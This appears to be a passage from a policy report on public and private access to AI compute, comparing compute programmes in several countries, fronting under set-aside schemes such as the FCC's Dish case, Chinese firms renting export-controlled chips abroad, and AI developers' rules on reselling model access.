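The NAIRR pilot depends on the companies that lead the AI market. Antypas counts 26 companies and non-profit groups that made in-kind contributions, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of March 2025, industry had supported 172 projects and federal agencies had supported 266, with some projects receiving support from both.

Donations let governments provide more compute on a small budget. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park offered one million hours on H100s. That is 20 times the sample request above. But donors can stop giving. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud contributions as "on pause".

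Representatives of every supplier sit on the committee that matches projects with machines. An applicant whose idea might compete with a supplier's products could reasonably worry about showing it to them. NAIRR lets applicants hide their proposals from the other partners if they ask only for government-funded computers, but they then give up the donated resources. There seems to be no public complaint that a supplier has misused a proposal or steered awards towards its customers.

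The government is now paying to make the arrangement permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre. That is $7 million a year to coordinate the programme, a sum that would buy few chips.

### Britain, Europe and India

Public programmes elsewhere are more clearly open to companies. Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine at Cambridge. Universities run the machines, and both academics and small and medium-sized companies can apply for time on them. A company using all of Isambard-AI at full speed for a month could perform only about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

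The European Union and its member states jointly own supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. In 2025 it began offering time through its "AI Factories", centres that combine these machines with technical help. Start-ups and small and medium-sized companies can use them for free. Beginners can apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and more experienced users for up to 50,000, and a third route serves larger projects. So a European start-up with no public grant can ask for as much computing as NAIRR's model applicant. A single approval rate would mean little for Britain or Europe, because each runs several routes with different tests.

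India has gone furthest in backing individual companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private data-centre companies such as Yotta supply the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for start-ups, researchers and others it approves. In 2025 the government quoted an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees, or less than a dollar, per GPU-hour.

The mission also asked for proposals to build Indian foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. It reported 506 proposals in spring 2025 and had chosen 12, or about 2%, by autumn. Most of the winners were start-ups, but they also included large technology companies such as Tech Mahindra, as well as a group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay.

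| Programme | Applications and awards | Size of an award | Who supplies the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's two calls | More than 20 proposals and four winners each time | 20 megawatts on average, then 50 | The winners build their own sites |
| US NAIRR pilot | More than 600 requests, 350 approved by April 2025 | 50,000 GPU-hours in a model request | Federally funded centres and private donors |
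| UK AI Research Resource | Several routes, no single rate | Varies by route | Government-funded university machines |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Several routes, no single rate | Up to 5,000 or 50,000 GPU-hours, or more for large projects | Publicly owned supercomputers |
| IndiaAI foundation models | 506 proposals, 12 chosen in 2025 | 4,096 H100s for six months, for the largest early award | Private companies, with a public subsidy |

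The Indian award in the table went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. It amounts to about 18 million GPU-hours, or 360 times NAIRR's model request. If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as many as Belfield estimates for GPT-4.

India gave a new company, Sarvam, enough computing for a serious attempt at a large model, which it could do only by concentrating its support. Sarvam's share was more than a tenth of the roughly 38,000 GPUs the government counted in the whole scheme that year. If officials had split the same GPU hours among 360 start-ups, each could have run a useful experiment, but none could have trained a model on that scale. Concentrating support makes the choice of recipient matter much more, though it does not prove favouritism.

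### Entry and growth remain unmeasured

The award figures record which companies received computing, but not what those companies would have done without it. Reviewers choose teams that already look capable, so winners may do better than rejected applicants even if the award makes no difference. Sarvam had raised private investment before its award and might have rented chips commercially without it, though probably fewer.

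Researchers would do better to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, because the two groups should have been similar beforehand. NAIRR would be a good place to try this, because it has received hundreds of requests and publishes each approved project's leader, institution and resources. Researchers would also need the refused applications, the reviewers' scores, and a record of each firm's later funding, staff and sales.

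NSF's evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 offers a choice of two questions about the pilot, each limited to a single topic area. One concerns lessons for designing the full programme, and the other concerns early outcomes or breakthroughs from research and training. Neither question requires a study to check whether any company entered a market.

Singapore's calls have produced only eight awards, too few for statistical analysis, and the 2026 awards are still provisional. But DayOne's case shows that an award can bring in a company with no previous site in the country. Its building was due to open in stages from 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it attracts customers from the older operators or lowers their prices.

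## When rights are reserved for a chosen group, who ends up using them?

A list of winners shows who holds each right, but not necessarily who uses it. The two are most likely to differ when a government reserves a share of rights or contracts for a designated group (a set-aside), because firms outside the group may be able to earn more from the same right.

Suppose a government reserves a block of computing capacity for small firms, and the firm that wins it could earn $60 million from it. A large company isn't eligible, but it could earn $100 million from the same capacity because it already has customers, engineers and cheap finance. If the large company pays $80 million for the right, each side ends up $20 million better off than if the small firm had kept it. Any price between $60 million and $100 million benefits both, so they have $40 million to share. The price will fall towards $60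 million if ten eligible firms hold similar rights and only one outsider wants them, and rise towards $100 million if ten outsiders want one right.

When the government bans the sale, the $40 million is still there, so the two sides have a reason to write a different contract with much the same result. The outsider can lend the holder money and take most of the income as repayment, run the business for a fee under a management contract, lease the capacity, or set up a front company with an eligible person as the owner on paper. One of these arrangements is rarely enough, because a lender with no say in the business risks the holder wasting the money, and a manager with no claim on the profits works for someone else's benefit.

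A ban does make the deal less attractive. Lawyers cost money, and the authority may cancel the right if it discovers the arrangement. If the contracts cost $5 million and the authority cancels the right with probability *c* before anyone earns anything, the deal still pays as long as

(1 − *c*) × 100 − 5 > 60

This holds for any *c* below 35%. With a one-in-ten chance of cancellation, the two sides would still have $25 million to share.

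The right now produces $100 million instead of $60 million, and the small firm has $80 million instead of $60 million. The government succeeded if it only wanted to make small firms richer, but it failed if it wanted them to learn a trade or compete with the large company, because the large company is doing the work.

### Import permits in Indonesia and Malaysia

Dutch trading houses and ethnic Chinese merchants dominated Indonesia's import trade at independence. In 1950 the government launched the Benteng ("fortress") programme, which reserved licences to import certain goods for indigenous Indonesians. The licences were valuable because foreign currency was scarce, and cheap at the official rate. But many of the new importers had no capital, warehouses or customers.

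Established traders had all three, and many made deals with licence holders. Indonesians called these partnerships "Ali-Baba", after Ali, the indigenous partner whose name was on the licence, and Baba, the Chinese Indonesian partner who ran the business. The number of registered importers rose from about 250 in 1950 to several thousand by the middle of the decade, and the government ended the programme in 1957. Sumitro Djojohadikusumo, an economist who was trade minister early in the programme, later argued that it would be worthwhile if three of every ten recipients became entrepreneurs, even if the other seven were parasites. Some of the new importers did build real businesses, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many.

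Malaysia has required approved permits for imported cars since about 1970, and it reserved many of them for Malay and other indigenous businesspeople to help them become car dealers. High duties and a limited supply of permits kept imported cars expensive, so a permit holder could sell one to a dealer for tens of thousands of ringgit. In 2005, under pressure from the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, the government disclosed who had received permits, and a handful of companies held a large share of them.

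From 2010 the government charged 10,000 ringgit for each permit. If a dealer would pay 40,000 ringgit for one, the holder still makes 30,000 ringgit by selling it. A fee can therefore return some money to the public without changing who sells the cars.

### A South African front company

South Africa favours firms with more black ownership, management and training in public contracting. Fronting there means making a firm look more empowered than it is, usually by giving black shareholders or partners a role only on paper.

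In the best-known court case, the state passenger rail agency, PRASA, had awarded a locomotive contract worth about 3.5 billion rand to Swifambo, a company with no record of supplying trains. The Spanish manufacturer Vossloh built the locomotives. The High Court set the contract aside in 2017, and the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2018. The courts found that Vossloh had controlled the work and paid Swifambo for the use of its empowerment status, and that Swifambo had gained no skills from the arrangement.

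### Discounts for small bidders in American spectrum auctions

The United States has the best-documented case, because two new companies spent eight years defending their arrangements before a regulator and the courts. When Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, it told the FCC, the radio regulator, to spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups. The FCC calls such firms designated entities.

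The FCC helped small firms with bidding credits, which are discounts on a winning bid. In the auction at issue, a firm with less than $40 million in average annual revenue got 15% off, and one with less than $15 million got 25% off. Anyone could win a licence, so an outsider used a small firm to get the discount. The FCC tried to prevent this by adding the revenue of anyone who controlled the small firm to the firm's own.

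The auction began in November 2014. Two of the applicants were new companies: SNR was 14 days old at the application deadline, and Northstar was eight days old. According to *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, neither had officers, directors or revenue. The satellite-television company Dish, which had annual revenue of about $13 billion, backed both and indirectly owned 85% of each.

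SNR won 357 licences and Northstar won 345, together 43.5% of the 1,614 on offer. Their bids came to $13.3 billion, and they claimed $3.3 billion in credits. Dish, SNR and Northstar had agreed to coordinate their bidding, and the FCC later concluded that the two small firms had bid in ways that served Dish's interests instead of competing with each other.

### How the FCC tested for control

An owner with 85% of the shares does not necessarily control a company, since the owners can attach the voting rights to the other 15%. The FCC therefore examined who controlled SNR and Northstar in practice, using six questions from a 1963 decision. The table gives the FCC's answers.

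| Question | What the FCC found |
|---|---|
| Who runs daily operations? | Dish, under a management contract that covered building towers, marketing, record keeping and negotiations |
| Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff? | Mostly Dish, and neither firm could pay anyone over $200,000 a year without its permission |
| Can the small firm freely use its own facilities? | No, because it could not offer a service incompatible with Dish's |
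| Who pays the costs? | Dish, which financed about 98% of the winning bids and limited borrowing from others to $25 million |
| Who receives the profits? | Mostly Dish, because the firms had to repay its loans first |
| Who makes the policy decisions? | Dish, including those on technology, the timetable for building networks and bidding |

The contracts promised SNR and Northstar "unfettered use" of their facilities and ultimate authority over staff. The FCC compared those clauses with the others and found that they had little practical effect. For example, each firm could in theory replace Dish as manager, but only by proving a serious breach in arbitration, or by giving 12 months' notice and repaying billions of dollars at a higher interest rate.

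The firms' agreements with Dish also gave them strong reasons to sell to it. Five years after getting its licences, each firm would have a single 30-day window in which it could require Dish to buy it at a guaranteed profit. That was the earliest point at which FCC rules let a designated entity sell to a large company without a penalty. If a firm let the window pass, its loans would come due two years later, probably before it had a network that earned any money. It also couldn't sell to anyone else for ten years without Dish's consent.

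In August 2015 the FCC refused the credits. The firms had disclosed their relationship with Dish, so the FCC did not accuse them of hiding anything, and it let them keep any licence they paid for in full. They bought some and made interim payments of about $516 million for defaulting on the rest.

### The case for SNR and Northstar

A new wireless company needs billions of dollars, and investors who supply that much want some protection. Under earlier FCC decisions, an investor can usually have a say in major matters, such as large debts, the sale of major assets and senior managers' pay, without counting as the controller. But many such protections together can amount to control, and the FCC had never published a precise limit.

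Northstar argued that it had followed the same pattern as "scores" of firms the FCC had approved, according to RCR Wireless' *Northstar disputes FCC decision to revoke bidding credits*. It had some support, since FCC staff had earlier granted credits to Denali Spectrum, a firm managed and 85% owned by the phone company Cricket. The D.C. Circuit replied that an approval without a written explanation does not bind the Commission. That answers the legal point, but other large companies may still have obtained discounts in a similar way, with less money at stake and less attention.

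Northstar's backers also included Doyon, a company with about 19,300 Alaska Native shareholders. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said the credit had put licences in the hands of new competitors and produced the largest win of FCC licences by minority-owned businesses, according to the Benton Institute's *Public Knowledge Responds to D.C. Circuit SNR Wireless v. FCC Decision* (2017). The claim is accurate about whose names were on the licences, but it is much harder to see SNR and Northstar as new competitors, because their contracts gave them strong reasons to sell to Dish before they had built much.

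The court upheld the FCC's finding of control in 2017, though it thought the evidence on the third question, the use of facilities, was "relatively thin". It also ruled that the FCC should have given the firms a chance to fix their contracts. In 2018 the firms dropped the management contracts, gave themselves freedom over pay, reduced their debts to Dish and added a second window for selling. But Dish could still block any significant borrowing, and it gained a new right to stop them leasing their spectrum to others. The FCC again found that Dish controlled them, and the D.C. Circuit's *Northstar Wireless, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) upheld that decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

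A regulator can't rely on a list of forbidden clauses alone. When the firms revised their contracts, they removed many of the terms the FCC had criticised, but they still could not raise money without Dish.

### Who has the licences now

Even without the discount, the licences that SNR and Northstar paid for ended up largely with Dish. By late 2020 Dish had bought all but 3% of Northstar's common shares from the managing shareholders, and in 2021 SNR's owners used their right to sell to Dish.

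The licences they gave up went back to the FCC and stayed there for years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the FCC's power to hold auctions expired in March 2023, and in December 2024 Congress directed it to sell the spectrum within 18 months. The new sale raised $3.57 billion for 200 licences and had seven winners, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Verizon accounted for $3.16 billion of that, almost nine-tenths, according to Inside Towers' *Big 3 Are Big Winners in Auction 113*.

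Dish's parent, EchoStar, would have had to make up the difference if the sale had raised less than $2.9 billion (Neenan, 2026, *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion*). Fierce Network's *Verizon emerges as biggest winner in AWS-3 auction* reports that EchoStar kept bidding until the total passed that mark and finished with two markets in Guam. In July 2026 the FCC told the companies that they owed nothing more under its rules for the defaults (FCC, 2026).

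The FCC caught the arrangement and the courts agreed, but most of the spectrum still ended up with two large companies. Much of it had gone unsold for more than 11 years. The FCC succeeded in saving taxpayers the $3.3 billion discount, but it did not get the new competitor that the discount was meant to encourage.

Smaller designated firms may have done better than this case suggests, but the overall record is not encouraging. *Channeling Diversity in the Public Spectrum*, an analysis of 28,354 applicants for 16,383 FCC licences, found that minority-owned businesses made up one in 10 applicants, one in 13 qualified bidders and fewer than one in 14 winners. Baynes and Bush found that minority bidders got fewer opportunities to own spectrum on average, even when the FCC offered race-based credits. Neither result shows what would have happened without credits, when the gap might have been wider.

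### Discounts that raised more money

Favouring weak bidders can increase what the government earns from an auction. Ayres and Cramton (1995) explain this in *The Case for Affirmative Action* with an example of two identical licences and four bidders who each want one. Two strong bidders would pay up to $100 million for a licence, and two weak ones up to $50 million. In an open auction, the strong bidders only have to outbid the weak ones, so each pays just over $50 million and the government gets about $100 million. If the government reserves one licence for the weak bidders, the strong bidders compete for the other and push its price to nearly $100 million. The weak bidders push the price of the reserved licence to nearly $50 million, so the government gets about $150 million.

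In a 1994 auction of licences for advanced paging, firms owned by women or minorities got a 40% credit on certain licences and could pay in instalments, which together halved the cost of a winning bid. PageMart, which was not eligible, held the high bids on five licences at $76 million. A minority-controlled company then started bidding against it, and PageMart ended up paying $93 million.

Ayres and Cramton first estimated that the preferences raised revenue by about $15 million, or 5%, by comparing the sale with one held a few months earlier that had much smaller preferences. A year later, their *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity* put the gain at $45 million. The large change suggests the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Prices could also have differed between the two sales for other reasons, such as changing expectations about the paging business. The PageMart episode is stronger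 evidence, because the rival bids came during the same auction.

The result depends on a shortage of strong bidders. If three strong bidders wanted the two licences in the example, an open auction would push both prices to about $100 million and raise $200 million. Reserving one licence would cut revenue to $150 million. The reservation also gives a licence to a firm that values it at $50 million while a firm that values it at $100 million goes without. A front company could exploit that $50 million difference, so a set-aside that raises revenue can still increase the reward for getting around it.

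### The timber auctions

The US Forest Service sells the right to cut timber and reserves some sales for small businesses, which are mostly logging companies. The larger bidders are mainly mills. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) uses data from sales open to everyone to model which firms enter an auction and what they bid. The model predicted prices and numbers of bidders in the reserved sales to within 5% of the real ones. This check matters because most of the paper's conclusions concern policies the Forest Service never tried.

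They estimate that reserving a sale reduced efficiency by 17% and the government's revenue by about 5%. Efficiency here means the value of the timber to the winner, after the costs of taking part. Revenue fell much less than efficiency because small firms entered more often when the mills were excluded. Without this extra entry, efficiency would have fallen by 28% and revenue by 30%.

Small firms would have won the same amount of timber if the Forest Service had given them a 6% subsidy in every auction instead of reserving some sales for them. Prices would have been 4% higher and efficiency 2% higher than under the set-aside programme, and the large firms' expected profit would have fallen by less than 2%. The subsidy would have done better because it lets a mill win when it values the timber far more than any small firm does. Under a set-aside, those are also the sales in which the mill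 would have the most to gain from a secret deal.

The Forest Service could also have kept set-asides but chosen better which sales to reserve. Small firms bid about as much as mills for the smallest tracts but much less for larger ones. Athey and colleagues calculate that reserving only the sales with the lowest expected loss would have given almost the same revenue and efficiency as having no preference.

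These results conflict with the paging auction less than they seem to. Both sets of economists find that help for weak bidders can increase competition, and agree that the outcome depends on how many strong bidders there are and who decides to take part. The effects are smaller where bidders are more alike. Athey and colleagues cite two studies of California highway contracts, where small firms received a bid preference. One found that the preference raised the state's costs by 3.8%, and the other put the increase below 1%.

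None of this shows what small firms did with the timber afterwards. A logging company has to sell its logs, and the buyer may be a mill that lost the auction. But that is an ordinary sale of a product, and the company has done the logging itself.

### Do small winners keep growing?

The best evidence on growth compares firms that narrowly won a public contract with firms that narrowly lost. In Brazil, Ferraz, Finan and Szerman found that winning at least one federal contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points in that quarter. The effect lasted well beyond the end of the contracts, partly because winners went on to win more public auctions and sell in other markets. Hvide and Meling also found that start-ups that won road contracts in Norway were larger several years later than those that narrowly lost.

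This supports the idea that a first contract can help a young firm establish itself. But these firms won their contracts by offering a good price and then did the work. A firm that hands a reserved contract to someone else gets the income without the experience, so there is less reason to expect it to grow. Designated status also gives firms a reason to stay small. A company that would lose a 25% discount when its revenue passes $15 million may turn down a new customer or split into two companies.

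### Fronting and ordinary subcontracting

Small companies that win contracts often hire others. A builder hires electricians, and a start-up with public computing time might pay a specialist to set up its training software. Banning all outside help would exclude the firms the policy is meant to reach and stop them learning from better firms.

The two differ in whether the holder could succeed or fail as a business of its own. A builder who hires an electrician can dismiss her and choose the next project, and loses money if the building is late. SNR and Northstar had little power to dismiss Dish or choose their technology, and could earn little beyond a guaranteed return. Swifambo held a contract with its client, but a foreign manufacturer did nearly all the work.

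How the share of work a start-up subcontracts changes over time matters more than the share in any one year. A start-up with three employees might properly subcontract 80% of a contract in its first year. If it is doing half of the work itself by the third year, it has learned something. If it is still doing only 20%, the arrangement looks more like a front, although regulators would need several years of records to know. A limit on subcontracting is much easier to enforce, but regulators would then be judging the start-up only by its first year.

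### Which parts carry over to AI compute

As in wireless, a newcomer with a reserved right to AI compute would probably have much to gain by passing it on. A large AI developer has more customers and better engineers, so it could earn much more from the same chips. Newcomers also need outside money at least as badly as new wireless companies did, and an investor who pays for 98% of a data centre would want protections like Dish's. The FCC's six questions would apply almost unchanged. A regulator could ask who decides which programs run on the chips, who pays for them, who keeps the income, and whether the licence holder could replace the company that operates them.

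Chips lose value much faster than spectrum. Dish could wait five years to buy SNR and Northstar because radio frequencies don't wear out or become obsolete. A five-year wait for AI chips would leave the buyer with old hardware, so an outsider would want to use the chips from the start. Leases and management contracts therefore seem more likely than a delayed purchase, and a rule that only restricts resale would not cover them.

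Model access differs from chips and spectrum because two firms can use it at once. If early access is worth $60 million to a small trusted partner and $100 million to an outsider, sharing it gives the two firms a gain of up to $100 million to divide, because the partner can still use it. The gain is smaller if the outsider competes with the partner. If it doesn't, the temptation to share is greater than with a chip that only one firm can use at a time.

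Rivals would also find it harder to catch a front company. After SNR and Northstar won, their detailed applications became public, and eight parties asked the FCC to refuse the credits. BIS keeps its licensing decisions confidential, and the White House has not published its list of trusted partners. Competitors would therefore have little information on which to base an objection, and AI regulators would have to do more of the investigating themselves.

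How much fronting a government can accept also depends on the purpose of the restriction. If one in ten small businesses in a timber programme is a front, the government has wasted some money, but the other nine may still benefit. If the same share of approved chip buyers are fronts for restricted companies, just one of them might supply enough computing power to defeat the purpose of the control.

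The findings on revenue apply to few current AI schemes. Bidding credits earned the FCC more money because strong bidders had to pay more to win. Singapore's calls, the American research computers and the list of trusted partners do not sell rights to the highest bidder, so there is no price for a weak rival to push up. The timber study may be more useful for public compute programmes, because it suggests that a modest discount can help small firms at a lower cost than reserving capacity for them. India's subsidy for GPU-hours is similar to such a discount, except that officials still choose who gets it.

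## Can outsiders rent what only approved firms may hold?

Chinese companies that American rules bar from buying Nvidia's best chips have rented them in Malaysia, Norway and Japan. A data-centre company owns the chips and keeps them on site, and the customer sends programs and receives results over the internet, as with any cloud service. An ineligible outsider can therefore get most of what Dish wanted from its contracts with SNR and Northstar, and it needs no front company because data centres rent out computing openly.

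### ByteDance and Tencent as tenants

The best-documented case is in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s, chips that Nvidia may not sell to China. A local company, Aolani Cloud, would own and run them. The cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, though it is unclear who was paying. Aolani was founded in late 2023 and had roughly $100 million of hardware at the time of the plan.

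Nvidia did not object, and said the export rules allow such clouds by design. Aolani said its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That can be true even if ByteDance decides how to use the chips. The FCC would have looked beyond ownership, because it also asked who paid and who ran things.

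ByteDance rented 2,304 B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a young British company backed by Nvidia. ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales, according to the Financial Times, cited in Dina (2026), *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. Nscale did not name ByteDance in the filing for its share listing. Tencent has agreed to rent about 6,000 newer chips from Nscale in Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*.

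Tencent also rents from Datasection, a Japanese company that recently moved from marketing services into data centres. Tencent is the only user of Datasection's chips near Osaka and will use most of a second site in Sydney, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting. A Tokyo firm acts as intermediary.

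Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had by far the biggest deal. It agreed to lease Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia for five years, at an estimated $7 billion (Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). The lease was legal at the time. Oracle cancelled it after American officials raised concerns, according to a Financial Times report of 4 November that Reuters could not verify. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* adds that officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had asked Tencent to support Chinese chips. If the report is right, Washington stopped the deal 11 days before releasing a rule that would have covered it.

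| Chinese customer | Host | Chips reported | Size relative to the November 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 108 times |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200 | 7 times |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | about 15,000 B200 and B300 | up to 60 times |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia, from 2027 | about 6,000 GB300 | about 27 times |
| Tencent | Oracle, South-East Asia (reportedly cancelled) | about 100,000 of an unknown type | about 130 times, if H100s |

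The last column shows how each deal compares with the November rule's licensing threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it.

The hosts do not seem to have charged Chinese customers a premium for being shut out. The Oracle lease comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, against roughly $2.80 for an H100 on a one-year contract. Tencent was buying in bulk for five years and paying about 30% in advance, which would lower the price, and the chips may have been old. Even so, a customer that can choose among several hosts doesn't have to pay any of them much of a premium. Datasection's first contract was worth $406 million over three years for 5,000 chips, in servers that cost $272 million. The remaining $134 million had to cover the building, power, staff and borrowing before any profit.

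### When renting began to need a licence

For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export. BIS had told them so, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it restricted chips sent to third countries "for" a company based in China, but the rule did not mention renting.

The November 2026 rule directly covers renting once Chinese companies get more than the threshold amount of computing from a data centre abroad. BIS also now says that the 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company had more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS has told companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves.

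On BIS's reading, a rental can meet one test but not the other. Suppose a Malaysian company has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to ByteDance. ByteDance is the main user, so the 2023 rule applies, but 600 chips are below the new rule's threshold. If the company instead has 10,000 chips and rents 1,000 to ByteDance, only the new rule applies.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They need one even if an American company runs them or they serve the customer through an intermediary. BIS exempts data centres that provide the computing only for systems that recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption might cover much of what TikTok does, but not training a chatbot.

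The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. ByteDance would therefore need no licence under this rule to rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer freely rent in Johor. One reason for the exemption is that BIS can monitor American data centres more easily than foreign ones. The exemption also shifts business from foreign hosts to American ones.

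It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to do this. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise it to control remote use as well as shipments. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026)), but the Senate has not. In early December several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). If Congress passes it, that should remove most doubts about BIS's authority over future rentals, but a host accused over a 2024 lease could still argue that BIS had told it renting was allowed.

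Nvidia told chip buyers that for now it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. A data-centre start-up may therefore need approval from its main supplier as well as from a government.

Some chips also reach China illegally. Bloomberg found loan documents showing Blackwell servers, the same generation as the B200, in a Shanghai data centre, and nobody has established how they got there. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg found no evidence that it had diverted these servers (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*).

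### What renting does for newcomers

Renting computing power to companies that could not buy chips helped several newcomers enter the data-centre business. Datasection became one of Asia's larger specialist AI clouds within months, and Aolani went from nothing to planning a cluster of 36,000 chips in under three years. The ban on chip sales to China gave these firms customers they would otherwise have had to win from Microsoft or Amazon.

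Smaller hosts now have the most to lose from a refused licence. One that earns 75% of its sales from ByteDance may not survive a refusal, while Oracle can lose a $7 billion contract and carry on. They also have to do more paperwork. A chip supplier must now collect the checks a data centre has run on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. A large cloud company already has staff for this, but a host with 20 employees has to hire them, and suppliers may prefer not to sell to it.

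Datasection is not worried about a change in American rules. Its contracts with Tencent let it withdraw if that happens, and it expects to find new customers after stopping work for a week or so at worst. It may be right while computing is scarce. In that case the rule would also help some start-ups, because they could rent chips that ByteDance gives up. But those chips come in blocks of thousands, so the next tenant is more likely to be another large company than a start-up.

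### Reselling a model

A firm can pass on access to a model without a data centre. Developers sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A gateway, or router, puts many companies' models behind one connection, so a programmer can switch between them with a single account.

OpenAI has long distinguished between building on its models and reselling access to them. Its *Business terms* (2023) let a customer offer the public an application that contained a model, but not resell or lease access to the customer's account. An *Enterprise agreement* from the same period let a customer share its login details with contractors working on its behalf, so it could subcontract work that used the model, but prohibited selling API keys (the codes that identify a paying account) without written consent.

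From 20 November 2026, gateways and other services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's prior approval. Ordinary applications built on a model do not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A legal-research tool that uses GPT-6 to summarise cases is clearly an application, and a service that passes a programmer's requests straight to GPT-6 is clearly a gateway. Many coding tools are harder to classify because they have features of their own but let the user pick the model.

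Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 similarly barred customers from reselling its services without express approval and from using them to build a competing product. In September 2025 it also stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms from places where it does not operate, such as China, wherever the company was based. Anthropic's test depends on who owns the customer, while BIS's depends mainly on who uses the chips. A Singaporean start-up majority-owned by a Chinese firm would fail Anthropic's test even if all its users were in Singapore.

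OpenAI has a real security case. On 30 September it disclosed what it called a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers, to train another model. On 24 and 25 July alone, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 such requests, and OpenAI linked over 15,000 users to the campaign. A gateway can make such campaigns harder to spot, since requests from thousands of strangers may arrive under one customer's name. It could also undo a trusted-partner scheme if one approved partner ran a gateway to a restricted model.

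But gateways also make it easy to leave OpenAI. A start-up that can switch to Claude by changing one line of code can bargain harder over price, and it can also try a small developer's model offered through the same gateway. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason, apart from security, to keep gateways few or weak, and the same approval rule would serve both purposes.

Outsiders could tell whether OpenAI's rule is meant to ensure safeguards or exclude rivals by looking at how OpenAI applies it. If two gateways keep the same records and check their customers equally well, but OpenAI approves only the one that doesn't belong to a rival developer, the records and checks cannot be the reason. A rival owner might still pose a greater risk, because it has more use for OpenAI's answers as training material, but OpenAI could deal with that by requiring stricter safeguards. Published conditions and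 a deadline for decisions would make the comparison possible.

The ban on training rivals with a model's answers is harder to judge, because such training lets a follower avoid much of the cost of the original work, which could discourage that work, but is also one of the cheaper ways for a newcomer to catch up. OpenAI's new policy forbids using its models to produce training data, labels, scores or rankings for a competing model, and it covers anyone who commissions such work or does it for others. A start-up that pays an outside firm to grade its model's answers would need to know whether that firm uses ChatGPT to do it.

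### Cursor, SpaceX and the two cut-offs

Cursor is a popular coding tool that offered its users models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026 and later renamed it Grok Build. In August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the tool's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the last day. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service.

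OpenAI extended the access past that date. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement under which Grok Build keeps OpenAI's models and gains the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither side disclosed the financial terms.

The outcome can support either view of OpenAI's motives. The owner was the same in December as in August, so if contract terms and better safeguards were enough to make SpaceX an acceptable customer, OpenAI could have asked for them without threatening a cut-off. But SpaceX may have agreed to them only because of the threat. Elon Musk had also sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX gave up only the ability to copy OpenAI's models or also accepted a worse price.

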